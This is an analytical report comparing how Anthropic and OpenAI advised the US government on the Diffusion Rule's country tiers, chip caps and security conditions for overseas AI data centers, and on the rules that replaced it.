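# How Anthropic and OpenAI differ on security conditions for AI compute built overseas

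## The US chip export rule that both companies were answering

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that develop large AI models. Both depend on specialized chips, mostly designed by the US firm Nvidia, and the US government controls where those chips may go. In 2025 the two companies gave the government different advice about chips in foreign data centers. Anthropic supported a new worldwide licensing system and wanted parts of it tightened. OpenAI wanted the government to trust more countries, and soon began arranging data centers abroad.

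Anthropic and OpenAI were both responding to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued it on January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. Exporters had until May 15 to comply, according to the rule's preamble. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before that date, so no exporter ever had to follow it. Its categories and numbers still shaped the argument, because both companies framed their requests as changes to it.

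### Why a government sets conditions on data centers abroad

Four risks lie behind the conditions, and a measure that deals with one of them may do nothing about another.

Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a banned country or user after a lawful export. A buyer in a permitted country takes delivery and then the chips are sent on, usually to China. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that American cloud companies want to build wherever power is cheap and subsidies are generous, and that each new site abroad is another place from which chips can be diverted.

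Remote access lets a customer in a banned country use chips over a network while the chips stay abroad, and for years this was legal. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As an example of the scale this could reach, CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

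Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can also be stolen, and whoever copies them has the model. A developer that serves customers from a foreign data center generally has to keep a copy of the weights there. A thief can copy them without moving any chips, so an inspector who counts chips would not detect the theft.

The last risk is dependence on the host government, which controls the land, electricity and police around a data center. It could seize the chips, or use that possibility to win concessions. Guards and encryption offer little protection against the state that licenses the guards, so the remaining safeguard is to limit how much computing a company puts in any one country. The Biden administration had a broader version of this worry. The White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial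 Intelligence* (2025), called it essential not to "offshore this critical technology".

### How the Diffusion Rule worked

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers and analysts called tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners: much of Western Europe, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Chips could go there without a license or a cap on quantity. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). By default, BIS would deny license applications for Tier 3, and it would treat Chinese companies the same way wherever they wanted to build.

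All other countries were in Tier 2, which put India, Israel and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. CSIS noted that Poland and the Baltic states were also in Tier 2, despite their strong support for US security policy. According to CSIS, this was because Washington also considered whether a country's own export enforcement matched America's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the rule's limits for Tier 2 countries in "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit in the 2025 debate, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is roughly 15,830. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the full regulatory text, let a buyer obtain 26.9 million points a year without a license and capped each country at 790 million.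 Dividing these by 15,830 gives about 1,699 and 49,905 H100s. CSIS's analysis gives 1,699 and 49,901, and the White House rounded the figures to 1,700 and 50,000.

| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit in points | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| No-license threshold, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, total for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a government-to-government agreement | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
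| Approved national operator, per company per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Until a country reached its cap, BIS would review license applications with a presumption of approval; after that, the agency's policy was to deny them. The cap applied to total exports over the three years, not counting chips exported before 2025. A government could raise its cap to as much as twice the original level by giving Washington assurances, which the White House described as commitments to align export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States.

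Orders under the no-license threshold did not count toward the cap. The Biden administration said that most chip orders were this small, and that universities and hospitals placed many of them. The rule applied the threshold to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. But the allowance renewed every calendar year, and the rule did not limit how many separate buyers one country could have. A buyer that used its full allowance every year from 2025 through 2027 would have acquired about 5,100 H100s. Anthropic later asked the government to lower the no-license threshold.

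Anyone who wanted to build at large scale needed approval as an operator. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had opened a pre-approval program to foreign data centers in October 2024, a few months before the Diffusion Rule split that program in two. A "national" operator could come from any country outside Tier 3 and received a growing allowance for each country where it was approved. A "universal" operator had to be headquartered in Tier 1 and could then build almost anywhere outside Tier 3 on a single authorization. Chips obtained under either type of approval did not count against the host country's cap.

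The rule's text is not quite consistent on what a national operator needed from governments. One paragraph requires an agreement between the operator's government and the United States for eligibility, while another provides only that Washington "may" seek assurances before granting approval. CSIS read the rule as strongly encouraging such an agreement.

Both kinds of operator had to meet the same long list of security requirements. Their data centers had to meet the standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Operators had to keep the weights of the most advanced models on machines that no other organization used, and monitor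 how fast data left through every connection to those machines. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a tightly defined interface. Former employees of the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could not have unescorted access.

To guard against diversion, the rule required operators to report the chips at each facility to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) twice a year. An applicant for national status also had to show how it would prove that its chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby. The rule covered seizure by a host government in a single line, which required operators to have procedures "to address and prevent" it. BIS did not specify what those procedures should be.

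The stronger protection against dependence on a host country was a set of limits on where universal operators could place their AI computing power. They could place no more than 25% of it outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one country outside Tier 1. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US company with a million H100s would therefore have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and could have put at most 70,000 in, say, the United Arab Emirates.

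The rule limited training separately. Without permission, an operator could not train a model above the rule's threshold outside Tier 1, or rent computing to a company from outside Tier 1 for such training. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, and the rule also required a license to export the weights of models above it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Models whose weights anyone can download were exempt. The rule still allowed operators to run finished models for customers abroad, which is the purpose of much of the computing that companies now want overseas.

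The rule would perhaps have changed less for the industry as a whole than the reaction suggested. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that over half of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States and over three quarters was in Tier 1. Some countries stood to gain. Buyers in parts of the Middle East had needed a license for any advanced chip, and the rule would have given them a license-free allowance. The losses were concentrated, and CSIS thought Malaysia, where capacity was on course to rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, would suffer most. It also thought the $6.5 billion that the American cloud company Oracle planned to invest there would probably break the 7% limit.

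The caps would also have become tighter over time, because they fixed a total amount of computing power while chips kept improving. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s equaled only about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s, then due later in 2025. A country held to a fixed total would fall further behind the frontier each year. CSIS took this to be the intention and doubted that Tier 2 governments would accept it. It expected some of them to build on openly available models, many of them Chinese, to depend less on Washington.

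### The withdrawal, and the law since then

On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. On the same day, it issued both guidance for companies on preventing diversion and a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The guidance did not replace the caps or the location limits.

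On July 31, 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, wrote to the secretaries of commerce and state about the Diffusion Rule's successor (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They agreed with critics that the rule was complicated and burdensome, but asked the administration to keep two parts of it: the incentive for companies to hold most of the computing that trains frontier models in the United States, and strong security requirements for data centers overseas. Their argument was mainly about industry. They wrote that the American share of world semiconductor production had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%, and that subsidies could draw AI computing abroad in the same way. That is a reason to limit where companies build even if no chips are smuggled.

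The replacement took another 16 months. Until then, the Diffusion Rule formally remained in place but was not enforced, and in practice exporters went back to following the older controls. Those required a license for some destinations, including the Gulf states, but not for much of Southeast Asia. BIS decided applications case by case and could attach conditions to each license. The UAE received its chips under these licenses.

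Meanwhile, the administration was focused on increasing exports. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, to offer foreign governments and companies complete packages of American chips, software and models. The Commerce Department opened its call for proposals in April 2026, with a deadline of June 30. Selected companies get faster reviews of their export licenses, priority for federal credit, and help from US officials in dealing with foreign governments, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. They still need a license wherever the export rules require one.

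Those rules changed on November 19, 2026. The new regulation formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the license requirement for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). It replaced them with two main controls on overseas data centers.

One deals with remote access. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million points of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. By the conversion above, that is about 760 H100s, well under half of the old no-license threshold. Linked data centers count together, and operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. According to the Bureau of Industry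 and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to bring the treatment of remote access closer to "existing controls on the physical shipment" of chips.

The other control, aimed at diversion, restores the older license requirements and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would end up elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). In those five countries, shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia on easier terms than a Malaysian company can.

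Morrison Foerster's list of changes includes neither of the senators' two requests. American companies face no general limit on the share of their computing they place abroad, and a foreign data center's security obligations to the US government depend largely on the conditions in its license. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027.

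## Anthropic's case for stricter limits and binding agreements

Anthropic stated its position in the spring of 2025, while exporters were preparing for the Diffusion Rule's May 15 deadline. On March 6, Anthropic (2025) proposed changes to the rule in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for a national AI Action Plan. The submission also included recommendations on electricity, laboratory security and government purchasing. In an April 29 letter to the Commerce Department, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company backed the rule and asked the government to strengthen it. It summarized the letter in a blog post the next day.

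### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's most urgent request in April was that the government keep the rule in force, with its deadlines unchanged, even if officials decided to revise it. The company expected AI systems with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in perhaps 18 to 36 months, and it thought Chinese companies would use any delay to stockpile chips. As evidence, it cited $16 billion of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, placed before Washington restricted it in April 2025. The orders show that buyers hurry when they expect a ban. But they were legal purchases by companies in China, so they don't show that buyers could have obtained the same quantities through other countries. Two weeks after the letter, the administration announced that it would drop the rule.

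Anthropic also asked for more money for export enforcement at BIS, and in April it added analysts and monitoring to the request. Neither document gives a figure.

The binding agreements in Anthropic's proposal were for countries at high risk of chip smuggling. Before such a country could host data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies, its government would have to sign an agreement with Washington and accept three duties:

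- align its export control system with that of the United States;
- take security measures against the smuggling of chips to China;
- stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

In April Anthropic extended the security measures to cover remote access by China as well as smuggling. Under the March wording, a host country could have let a Chinese company rent chips remotely, as long as the chips stayed in the data center.

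The Diffusion Rule already let a country raise its cap by signing an agreement with the US government. But an American cloud company with universal approval could build in a Tier 2 country that had signed no such agreement. As worded, Anthropic's condition would have covered that company's data centers too.

Anthropic did not name the high-risk countries or say whether the 50,000-chip limit applied per site or per country. It also based the limit on the number of chips, whereas the rule used processing performance. By CSIS's conversion, 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s would equal about 189,000 H100s, so Anthropic's limit would become looser with each new generation of chips.

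One of Anthropic's April requests would have loosened the rule by letting countries with strong data center security and technology controls move to another tier and buy more chips. A Tier 2 country promoted to Tier 1 would have had no cap, while the rule's own agreements could only double the cap. The March submission had no such proposal. Anthropic's blog post *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) proposed more narrowly that Tier 2 countries with good security could get more chips by signing agreements.

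### The no-license threshold

Anthropic wanted the government to lower the no-license threshold of 1,700 H100s. It put the price of that many chips at about $40 million and objected that such orders went through without review and did not count toward the country cap. It did not propose a new number, but wanted the End-User Review Committee, which includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, to choose one after weighing the smuggling risk against ordinary trade.

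Thirty buyers that each took 1,690 chips would together hold 50,700, slightly more than the cap allowed a whole country over three years. They could buy that many in a single year and start again the next January, and the country could still import its full 50,000 under the cap.

In the blog post, Anthropic also wrote that people could "make multiple purchases just under this limit to avoid scrutiny." This was wrong for a single buyer, because the annual limit applied to shipments from all exporters combined, according to BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*. The buyer had to certify beforehand that it had not used up its allowance, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification. Exporters also had to notify BIS before making a shipment of 3.2 million points, or about 200 H100s. Companies with a Chinese parent could not use the exception. No one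 could use it for sales through distributors, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a government notice to exporters.

A smuggler would therefore have needed about thirty companies with no visible common owner. This was plausible, since Anthropic pointed out in its letter that Chinese firms were quickly setting up shell companies in third countries, and the certificates depended on the honesty of whoever signed them. A lower threshold would have made this scheme more expensive without ending it. At 170 chips, the smuggler would have needed about 300 shell companies, and BIS would have had to review many more orders from universities and hospitals. Checking who really owns the buyers would address the problem more directly, but it takes investigators, so the request for BIS funding is arguably more important than the request about the threshold.

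### The smuggling cases and Nvidia's reply

Of the cases in the April letter, one from Singapore, a Tier 2 country, best supports the rule. Anthropic says prosecutors there alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. That is almost ten times the price of an order at the no-license threshold, so under the rule the people behind the scheme would have needed a license or about ten separate buyers. Anthropic also cited reporting that several smuggling operations regularly handled deals of more than $100 million.

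Another case is much weaker. Between 2020 and 2023, a South Korean company sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, to China. They averaged about $226 each, around a hundredth of the price of an H100, so few can have been advanced AI chips. South Korea was also in Tier 1, where the rule required no license and set no cap.

Anthropic's most colorful examples were processors hidden in a false pregnancy belly and others packed with live lobsters. On May 1 an Nvidia spokesperson called these "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics," according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning 'Tall Tales' About Chip Restrictions*. Both incidents come from press reports that Anthropic cited in its footnotes. The woman with the false belly was carrying about 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers, and the processors packed with lobsters were Nvidia graphics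 processors that drivers were taking out of Hong Kong. Nvidia had a point that neither incident shows how anyone would smuggle a rack of AI servers, but its reply doesn't weaken the Singapore case.

Nvidia objected more broadly that American companies should meet Chinese competition with innovation. It had opposed the rule from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported in January.

### The offshoring argument and Oracle's objections

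Anthropic's other main argument, which does not depend on chip smuggling, was that data centers built overseas would take the place of data centers in the United States. AI chips and electricity grid equipment were both in short supply, and Anthropic argued that the industry could not build at scale in both places in the near term.

Anthropic expected some governments to offer American companies hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to build data centers on their territory. It thought companies would accept if there were no controls. It concluded that within three to five years the United States could depend on foreign data centers to run AI models for its own population, and possibly to train models as well.

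As precedents, Anthropic cited the decline in American chip production that Senators Warren and Rounds later raised, as well as solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which Americans first developed and Chinese companies came to dominate. The rule's caps were meant to reverse the incentive, so that a government that wanted large amounts of computing would have to invest in the United States and comply with its export controls.

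In March, Anthropic warned that authoritarian governments were already using cheap energy to attract American AI companies. If developers trained models or stored model weights in those countries, it said, others might steal the weights, or the host government might use its control of the site for coercion.

Anthropic asked the government to add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, and said that without enough electricity at home developers might have to move abroad. In that case, caps on foreign sites would leave some chips without power unless the United States also built the power plants. The comparison with semiconductors is imperfect because the most advanced chip production went largely to Taiwan, which was in Tier 1. Caps on Tier 2 countries would not have prevented a similar move. Only the requirement that American companies keep half of their computing at home would have. Anthropic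 gave no calculation for its estimate of three to five years.

Oracle, a cloud provider that was planning to build in Malaysia, had attacked the rule in February. In *America Last?*, its executive vice president, Glueck (2025), called the rule market allocation, saying the government was deciding how many chips each country could have with no clear standard for assigning countries to tiers. A cloud company that used its full 7% in each country would reach its 25% limit for Tier 2 after only three and a half countries. Glueck also objected that the security standard for approved operators required data centers to be under US jurisdiction, so by Oracle's count no data center abroad met it. Anthropic did not propose changing that standard.

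The deeper disagreement is about what countries would do if they could not get American chips. Oracle's Glueck expected them to buy from China and make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Anthropic answered that China did not have enough chips to sell. Huawei's newest chip delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only about 20% of the chips from an earlier Huawei line left the factory without defects. Buyers can hardly make up for weaker chips with quantity when the supplier is short of them. Oracle's argument is stronger for AI models, since a country can download DeepSeek's and run them on whatever hardware it has.

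Oracle also argued that chips in a cloud data center are hard to divert because the cloud company owns them and knows where they are. That seems right for American operators, but it doesn't establish who is using the chips, a problem Anthropic added to its proposal in April.

All three companies had money at stake. Oracle and Nvidia wanted foreign customers. Anthropic needed chips, and limits on foreign buyers would have left more chips for American AI companies.

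### After the rule's withdrawal

Anthropic did not campaign to restore the Diffusion Rule. When the White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed most of it and again warned that a power shortage could push developers overseas, but did not mention the rule. Its main complaint about export controls was now the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China after all.

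In September, Representative Haley Stevens asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, which loopholes were most urgent. The H20 again came first in the written answers Clark (2025) gave a House committee in *Questions for the Record*. He also called smuggling through third countries urgent, cited the Singapore case again and supported a proposal to give BIS $303 million. He did not address Stevens's question about how to avoid straining relations with allies.

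By December, Anthropic was putting more weight on who runs a data center. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), its head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should spread American models on American chips in American data centers. Chhabra also called for closing the remote-access loophole, but his specific proposal was to restrict Chinese companies' use of American models, not their rental of chips. Anthropic had already stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chhabra also proposed voluntary "trusted AI" standards that allied countries could adopt together.

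That month Anthropic also commented on the administration's AI exports program. It supported exports of American AI in data centers "operated by trusted U.S. companies," according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative*, and wanted a "trusted" status for the partners in each project. In the spring Anthropic had wanted most of the conditions to depend on the host country, but now it wanted them to depend largely on the operator, which was closer to Oracle's position.

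Anthropic's fullest statement since then is *2028* (May 2026), a paper on competition with China. In it, Anthropic asked the government to tighten controls on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centers, spend more on enforcement, and keep promoting American AI abroad, but did not request tiers or country caps. It estimated that the requested measures, together with action against Chinese copying of American models, could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

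The paper also gives a fuller answer to Oracle. Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, Chinese companies sell data centers around the world, but they can spare the chips only because China meets its own needs with American chips that it has bought under license, smuggled or used remotely. If that is correct, the way to limit Chinese exports is to cut off China's access to American chips, and caps on other countries matter less. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compared the company's policy papers to religious doctrine and accused Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence.

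Some of what Anthropic wanted has since advanced. According to Morrison Foerster, the regulation that replaced the Diffusion Rule restricts remote access. BIS has also asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, according to S&P Global. Money may not be the only constraint on enforcement. At the time of the S&P Global report, BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

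### Anthropic's own computing and funding abroad

Most of Anthropic's planned computing is in the United States. It committed $50 billion to American data centers in November 2025, and Anthropic (2026) said the "vast majority" of the new capacity from a larger deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom would also be there. A new venture to build data centers for Anthropic, with the Australian investor Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, will also focus on the United States at first, according to Macquarie (2026).

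But the company is expanding abroad. Anthropic announced that its agreement with Amazon, for up to five gigawatts, includes more capacity in Asia and Europe to run models for customers there. It has also begun hiring its first data center team outside the United States, with positions in London and Sydney, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US*. Until then it had relied on cloud companies. By June 2026 it was advertising eight computing jobs in Australia and Japan, according to The News International's *Anthropic hires 8 for Asia-Pacific data center expansion* (2026).

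In September 2026, Queensland premier David Crisafulli announced that Anthropic would move into a new data center park in the state (Dunya News, *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says*, 2026). It is the company's first lease in Australia. The campus near Brisbane is planned to reach 2.16 gigawatts and open in 2027, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* (2026).

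Australia, Japan and Britain were all in Tier 1, so these plans are compatible with the country limits that Anthropic supported. They fit less well with its argument about offshoring. If there are too few chips to supply every site at once, chips sent to Brisbane can't be used in the United States, even though Australia is an ally.

In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees that the company would seek money from Emirati and Qatari investors, and conceded that this would "enrich dictators," according to The Decoder, which cited a message obtained by WIRED. Anthropic had earlier ruled out Saudi investment on national security grounds. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports Amodei's estimate that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest.

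Amodei wanted purely financial investment and still opposed large training clusters in the region. This is consistent with what Anthropic told the White House in March, because a shareholder cannot seize chips or copy model weights the way a host government might. Still, a large investor has some influence, because it can refuse to join the next funding round. Amodei told employees that without Gulf capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier."

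## OpenAI's case for trusting more countries

On March 13, 2025, a week after Anthropic's submission for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent its own to the same White House office. Lehane (2025), who signed it as OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wanted the government to keep the Diffusion Rule's three groups of countries but move many more countries into the most trusted one. He also wanted to end the caps on how much computing power a country could import.

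Lehane openly approached the question as a seller. He described the "total addressable market" for American AI as the whole world except China and a few of its allies, and the "serviceable" market as the countries that would prefer to build on democratic AI. He thought export policy should both keep chips from China and win over as many of those countries as possible.

### The redrawn tiers

OpenAI used Roman numerals for its version of the groups.

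| Tier | Countries | Terms for American chips |
|---|---|---|
| I | US allies, and other countries that commit to democratic AI and pose a relatively low risk of diversion | No country cap; security requirements for data centers |
| II | Only countries with a history of failing to stop diversion to Tier III | Tier I security requirements, plus extra governance controls and hardware protections |
| III | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Strict export controls, possibly wider than before |

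The Diffusion Rule put countries in Tier 2 by default, while OpenAI's proposal would have put a country in Tier II only if it had a bad record. OpenAI did not publish a list of countries, but India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland would have had a good chance of reaching Tier I.

Lehane's measures for Tier I included ending country caps. The original Tier 1 had no caps, so this would have helped only the countries moving up. He introduced his measures for Tier II as additions to "the steps above", which suggests that he wanted no caps there either.

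The tests leave some countries without a tier. A government with a clean record that declines to commit to democratic AI fails the test for Tier I, but it has done nothing that would put it in Tier II. Lehane also did not explain how much diversion makes a "history", or how long that history counts. A strict reading would demote South Korea because one company there sent banned chips to China. Singapore's prosecution of an alleged smuggling scheme could show either failure or good enforcement. A clean record also proves little if a country has never had many advanced chips to divert.

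Like Anthropic, OpenAI wanted tighter controls on China itself. Lehane suggested extending them to the chips needed to run models at scale and for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. He also wanted Washington to coordinate global bans on Huawei's chips.

### What OpenAI would require of data centers

Lehane suggested four security requirements for data centers in Tier I:

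- no relationships with the military or intelligence services of Tier III countries, and no use of the site for those countries' military or intelligence work, or for human rights violators;
- no Chinese-made equipment, and no models that violate users' privacy and create security risks;
- corporate control by companies based in Tier I countries;
- regularly updated controls on cybersecurity, model weights and staff, which Tier I governments would ideally coordinate.

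For an ordinary data center in Japan, this list is stricter than the Diffusion Rule, which reserved its security requirements for approved operators. But Lehane wrote only that the requirements "could include" these items. The rule on corporate control would also weaken as Tier I grew, because companies from each new member country would qualify. If the United Arab Emirates joined, an Emirati company could control a data center that uses American chips.

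Buyers in Tier II could still get advanced chips if they met the Tier I requirements, added further corporate governance controls and used "hardware-enabled mechanisms" against diversion. These are features of a chip or server that could, for example, confirm its location. They were the main extra safeguard for the countries with the worst records, but OpenAI considered the technology unfinished. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane asked the government to help companies "mature" such mechanisms so that they could improve security in the future.

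OpenAI also proposed a "Compact for AI" among the United States, its allies and partner nations. Members would get easier access to capital and supply chains and would agree to some common standards for protecting data centers and the technology in them. The compact is the submission's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's binding agreements with host governments, but Lehane did not specify the standards or make membership a condition for receiving chips.

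### Wide adoption as a security gain

OpenAI argues that a country refused American AI will buy from China instead. Washington then cannot set the data center's security standard, inspect it or threaten to withhold the next shipment, and Beijing gains that influence. Lehane expected China to push its AI systems through the Belt and Road Initiative, its program of building and financing infrastructure abroad, as it had with Huawei's equipment. He warned that the Chinese government could order DeepSeek to manipulate its models or hand over users' data. If he is right, the United States could lose more from a country running its hospitals and power grid on Chinese AI than from some smuggled chips, and the loss could last for decades.

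But the Diffusion Rule let most countries, those in Tier 2, import American chips up to a cap. OpenAI's argument therefore applies fully only to a country that wanted more chips than its cap allowed and could get the rest from China.

China's ability to supply those chips is doubtful if Huawei's output is as small as the estimate Anthropic cited. Chinese companies are nonetheless trying to sell abroad. According to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), Huawei and Alibaba market "AI in a box" packages of chips, cloud services and trained models to less technically sophisticated customers. Such a package might be enough for a ministry, but it doesn't show that China could equip a campus that needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

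The argument is much stronger for models, as Oracle's was. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes several Chinese models that are near the frontier, available for anyone to download, and widely adopted around the world. Export controls on American chips do little to stop their spread, and selling more chips doesn't stop it either, since a buyer can run a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware.

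OpenAI responded most directly to the free Chinese models by releasing free models of its own. In August 2025 it published its most capable downloadable models so far and made them part of its program for governments, according to OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). A government can run these models on computers it already has.

People can also adopt American AI without a data center in their country. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that OpenAI has put a version of ChatGPT into every secondary school in Estonia, where over 60% of teachers use it weekly. Its description of the partnership does not mention a data center. Governments still have reasons to want local computing, such as laws that keep medical or military data in the country. Those reasons support data centers sized for a country's own needs, which for most countries would be far smaller than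 the largest campuses.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the argument. It needs customers around the world to pay for its investments, as Axios noted in May 2025.

### Whether a rule can define "democratic"

Lehane gave three principles for democratic AI. The first is a free market with fair competition. The second is freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, within common safety standards. The third is that governments must not use AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. None of these requires elections, so a monarchy could qualify by promising to use AI in line with them.

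Under the proposal, the US government would set out the principles and countries would commit to them. Lehane asked for a transparent process for promoting countries from Tier II, but he did not describe how a Tier I country that broke its commitments would lose that status. He also did not propose a way to measure compliance or name an agency to check it.

The principle against amassing power matters most and is the hardest to check. OpenAI can monitor how a government uses ChatGPT, but not what the police do with another company's model or with a free one running on the same kind of chips. A usable rule might require governments to publish how their police and intelligence services use AI and to let independent courts hear complaints, with chip shipments suspended after a finding of abuse, but OpenAI didn't propose anything this specific.

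Axios reported that there is plenty of disagreement, in the United States and elsewhere, about what democratic AI means, and that OpenAI would work with the US government to determine where its technology could go. That leaves much of the judgment to the government, and it can change with each administration. OpenAI does not claim the authority to decide alone. It wrote in its 2026 principles for national security partnerships that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body."

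In its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), ITIF doubted that the idea would even help sell American AI. It advised the Commerce Department to promote the technology's economic and security benefits, not to use "values-based framing."

The other half of OpenAI's test for Tier I, a low risk of diversion, is easier to turn into a rule. Officials can count missing chips, prosecutions and failed inspections, even if they disagree about how to weigh them.

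### The offer to governments and its security terms

OpenAI began OpenAI for Countries on May 7, 2025, six days before the Trump administration said it would drop the Diffusion Rule. OpenAI (2025) offered to help governments build data centers, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and raise national start-up funds with local and OpenAI money. It aimed for ten projects in the first phase, all coordinated with the US government.

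In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, which OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) describes as a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. This partly answers the worry that foreign data centers will replace American ones, because some foreign money would fund American infrastructure. But OpenAI did not set a ratio between what a country invests in the United States and what OpenAI helps build in that country.

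On May 17 OpenAI added a link to a short paper on security. In it, OpenAI promised that no person or organization would get access to its models, information systems or intellectual property without its direct approval. It also promised to assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, because some models may be too dangerous for certain locations under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

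Both promises protect models, but only to a limited extent. OpenAI did not say who would carry out the assessments, whether it would publish them or what result would keep a model out of a country. Its approval would offer little protection if a host government took over the building. OpenAI also cannot approve each user of the downloadable models it added to the program in August, though it chose to publish their weights.

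The paper's other commitments are general. OpenAI wrote that it would keep investing in protection against physical attacks, insiders, compromised suppliers and advanced hackers. It mentioned strong cryptography and "zero-trust architecture", in which a system verifies every request, even one from inside its own network. These methods are sensible, but an outsider could not use the paper to decide whether a particular data center had enough of these protections.

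OpenAI named no security standard in the paper and offered no outside audit, although the Diffusion Rule had required both of approved operators. The paper contains no plan for counting chips or screening customers who rent them remotely. It also places no duties on the host government, such as preventing smuggling or staying out of the server rooms.

Two bans that OpenAI suggested in March are also missing, one on Chinese equipment and one on ties to Chinese military and intelligence services. OpenAI may well have accepted stricter terms in private contracts, and the US government can impose them through export licenses. OpenAI wrote that it was working with the officials who oversee export controls. But its public promises alone would not meet the requirements it had suggested to the White House two months earlier.

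### From tiers to consortia

In September 2025 OpenAI added principles for the program to its original announcement, and in February 2026 it added another set on adapting ChatGPT to different countries. By then the US government no longer sorted countries into tiers, and OpenAI's export proposals were about how to organize sales.

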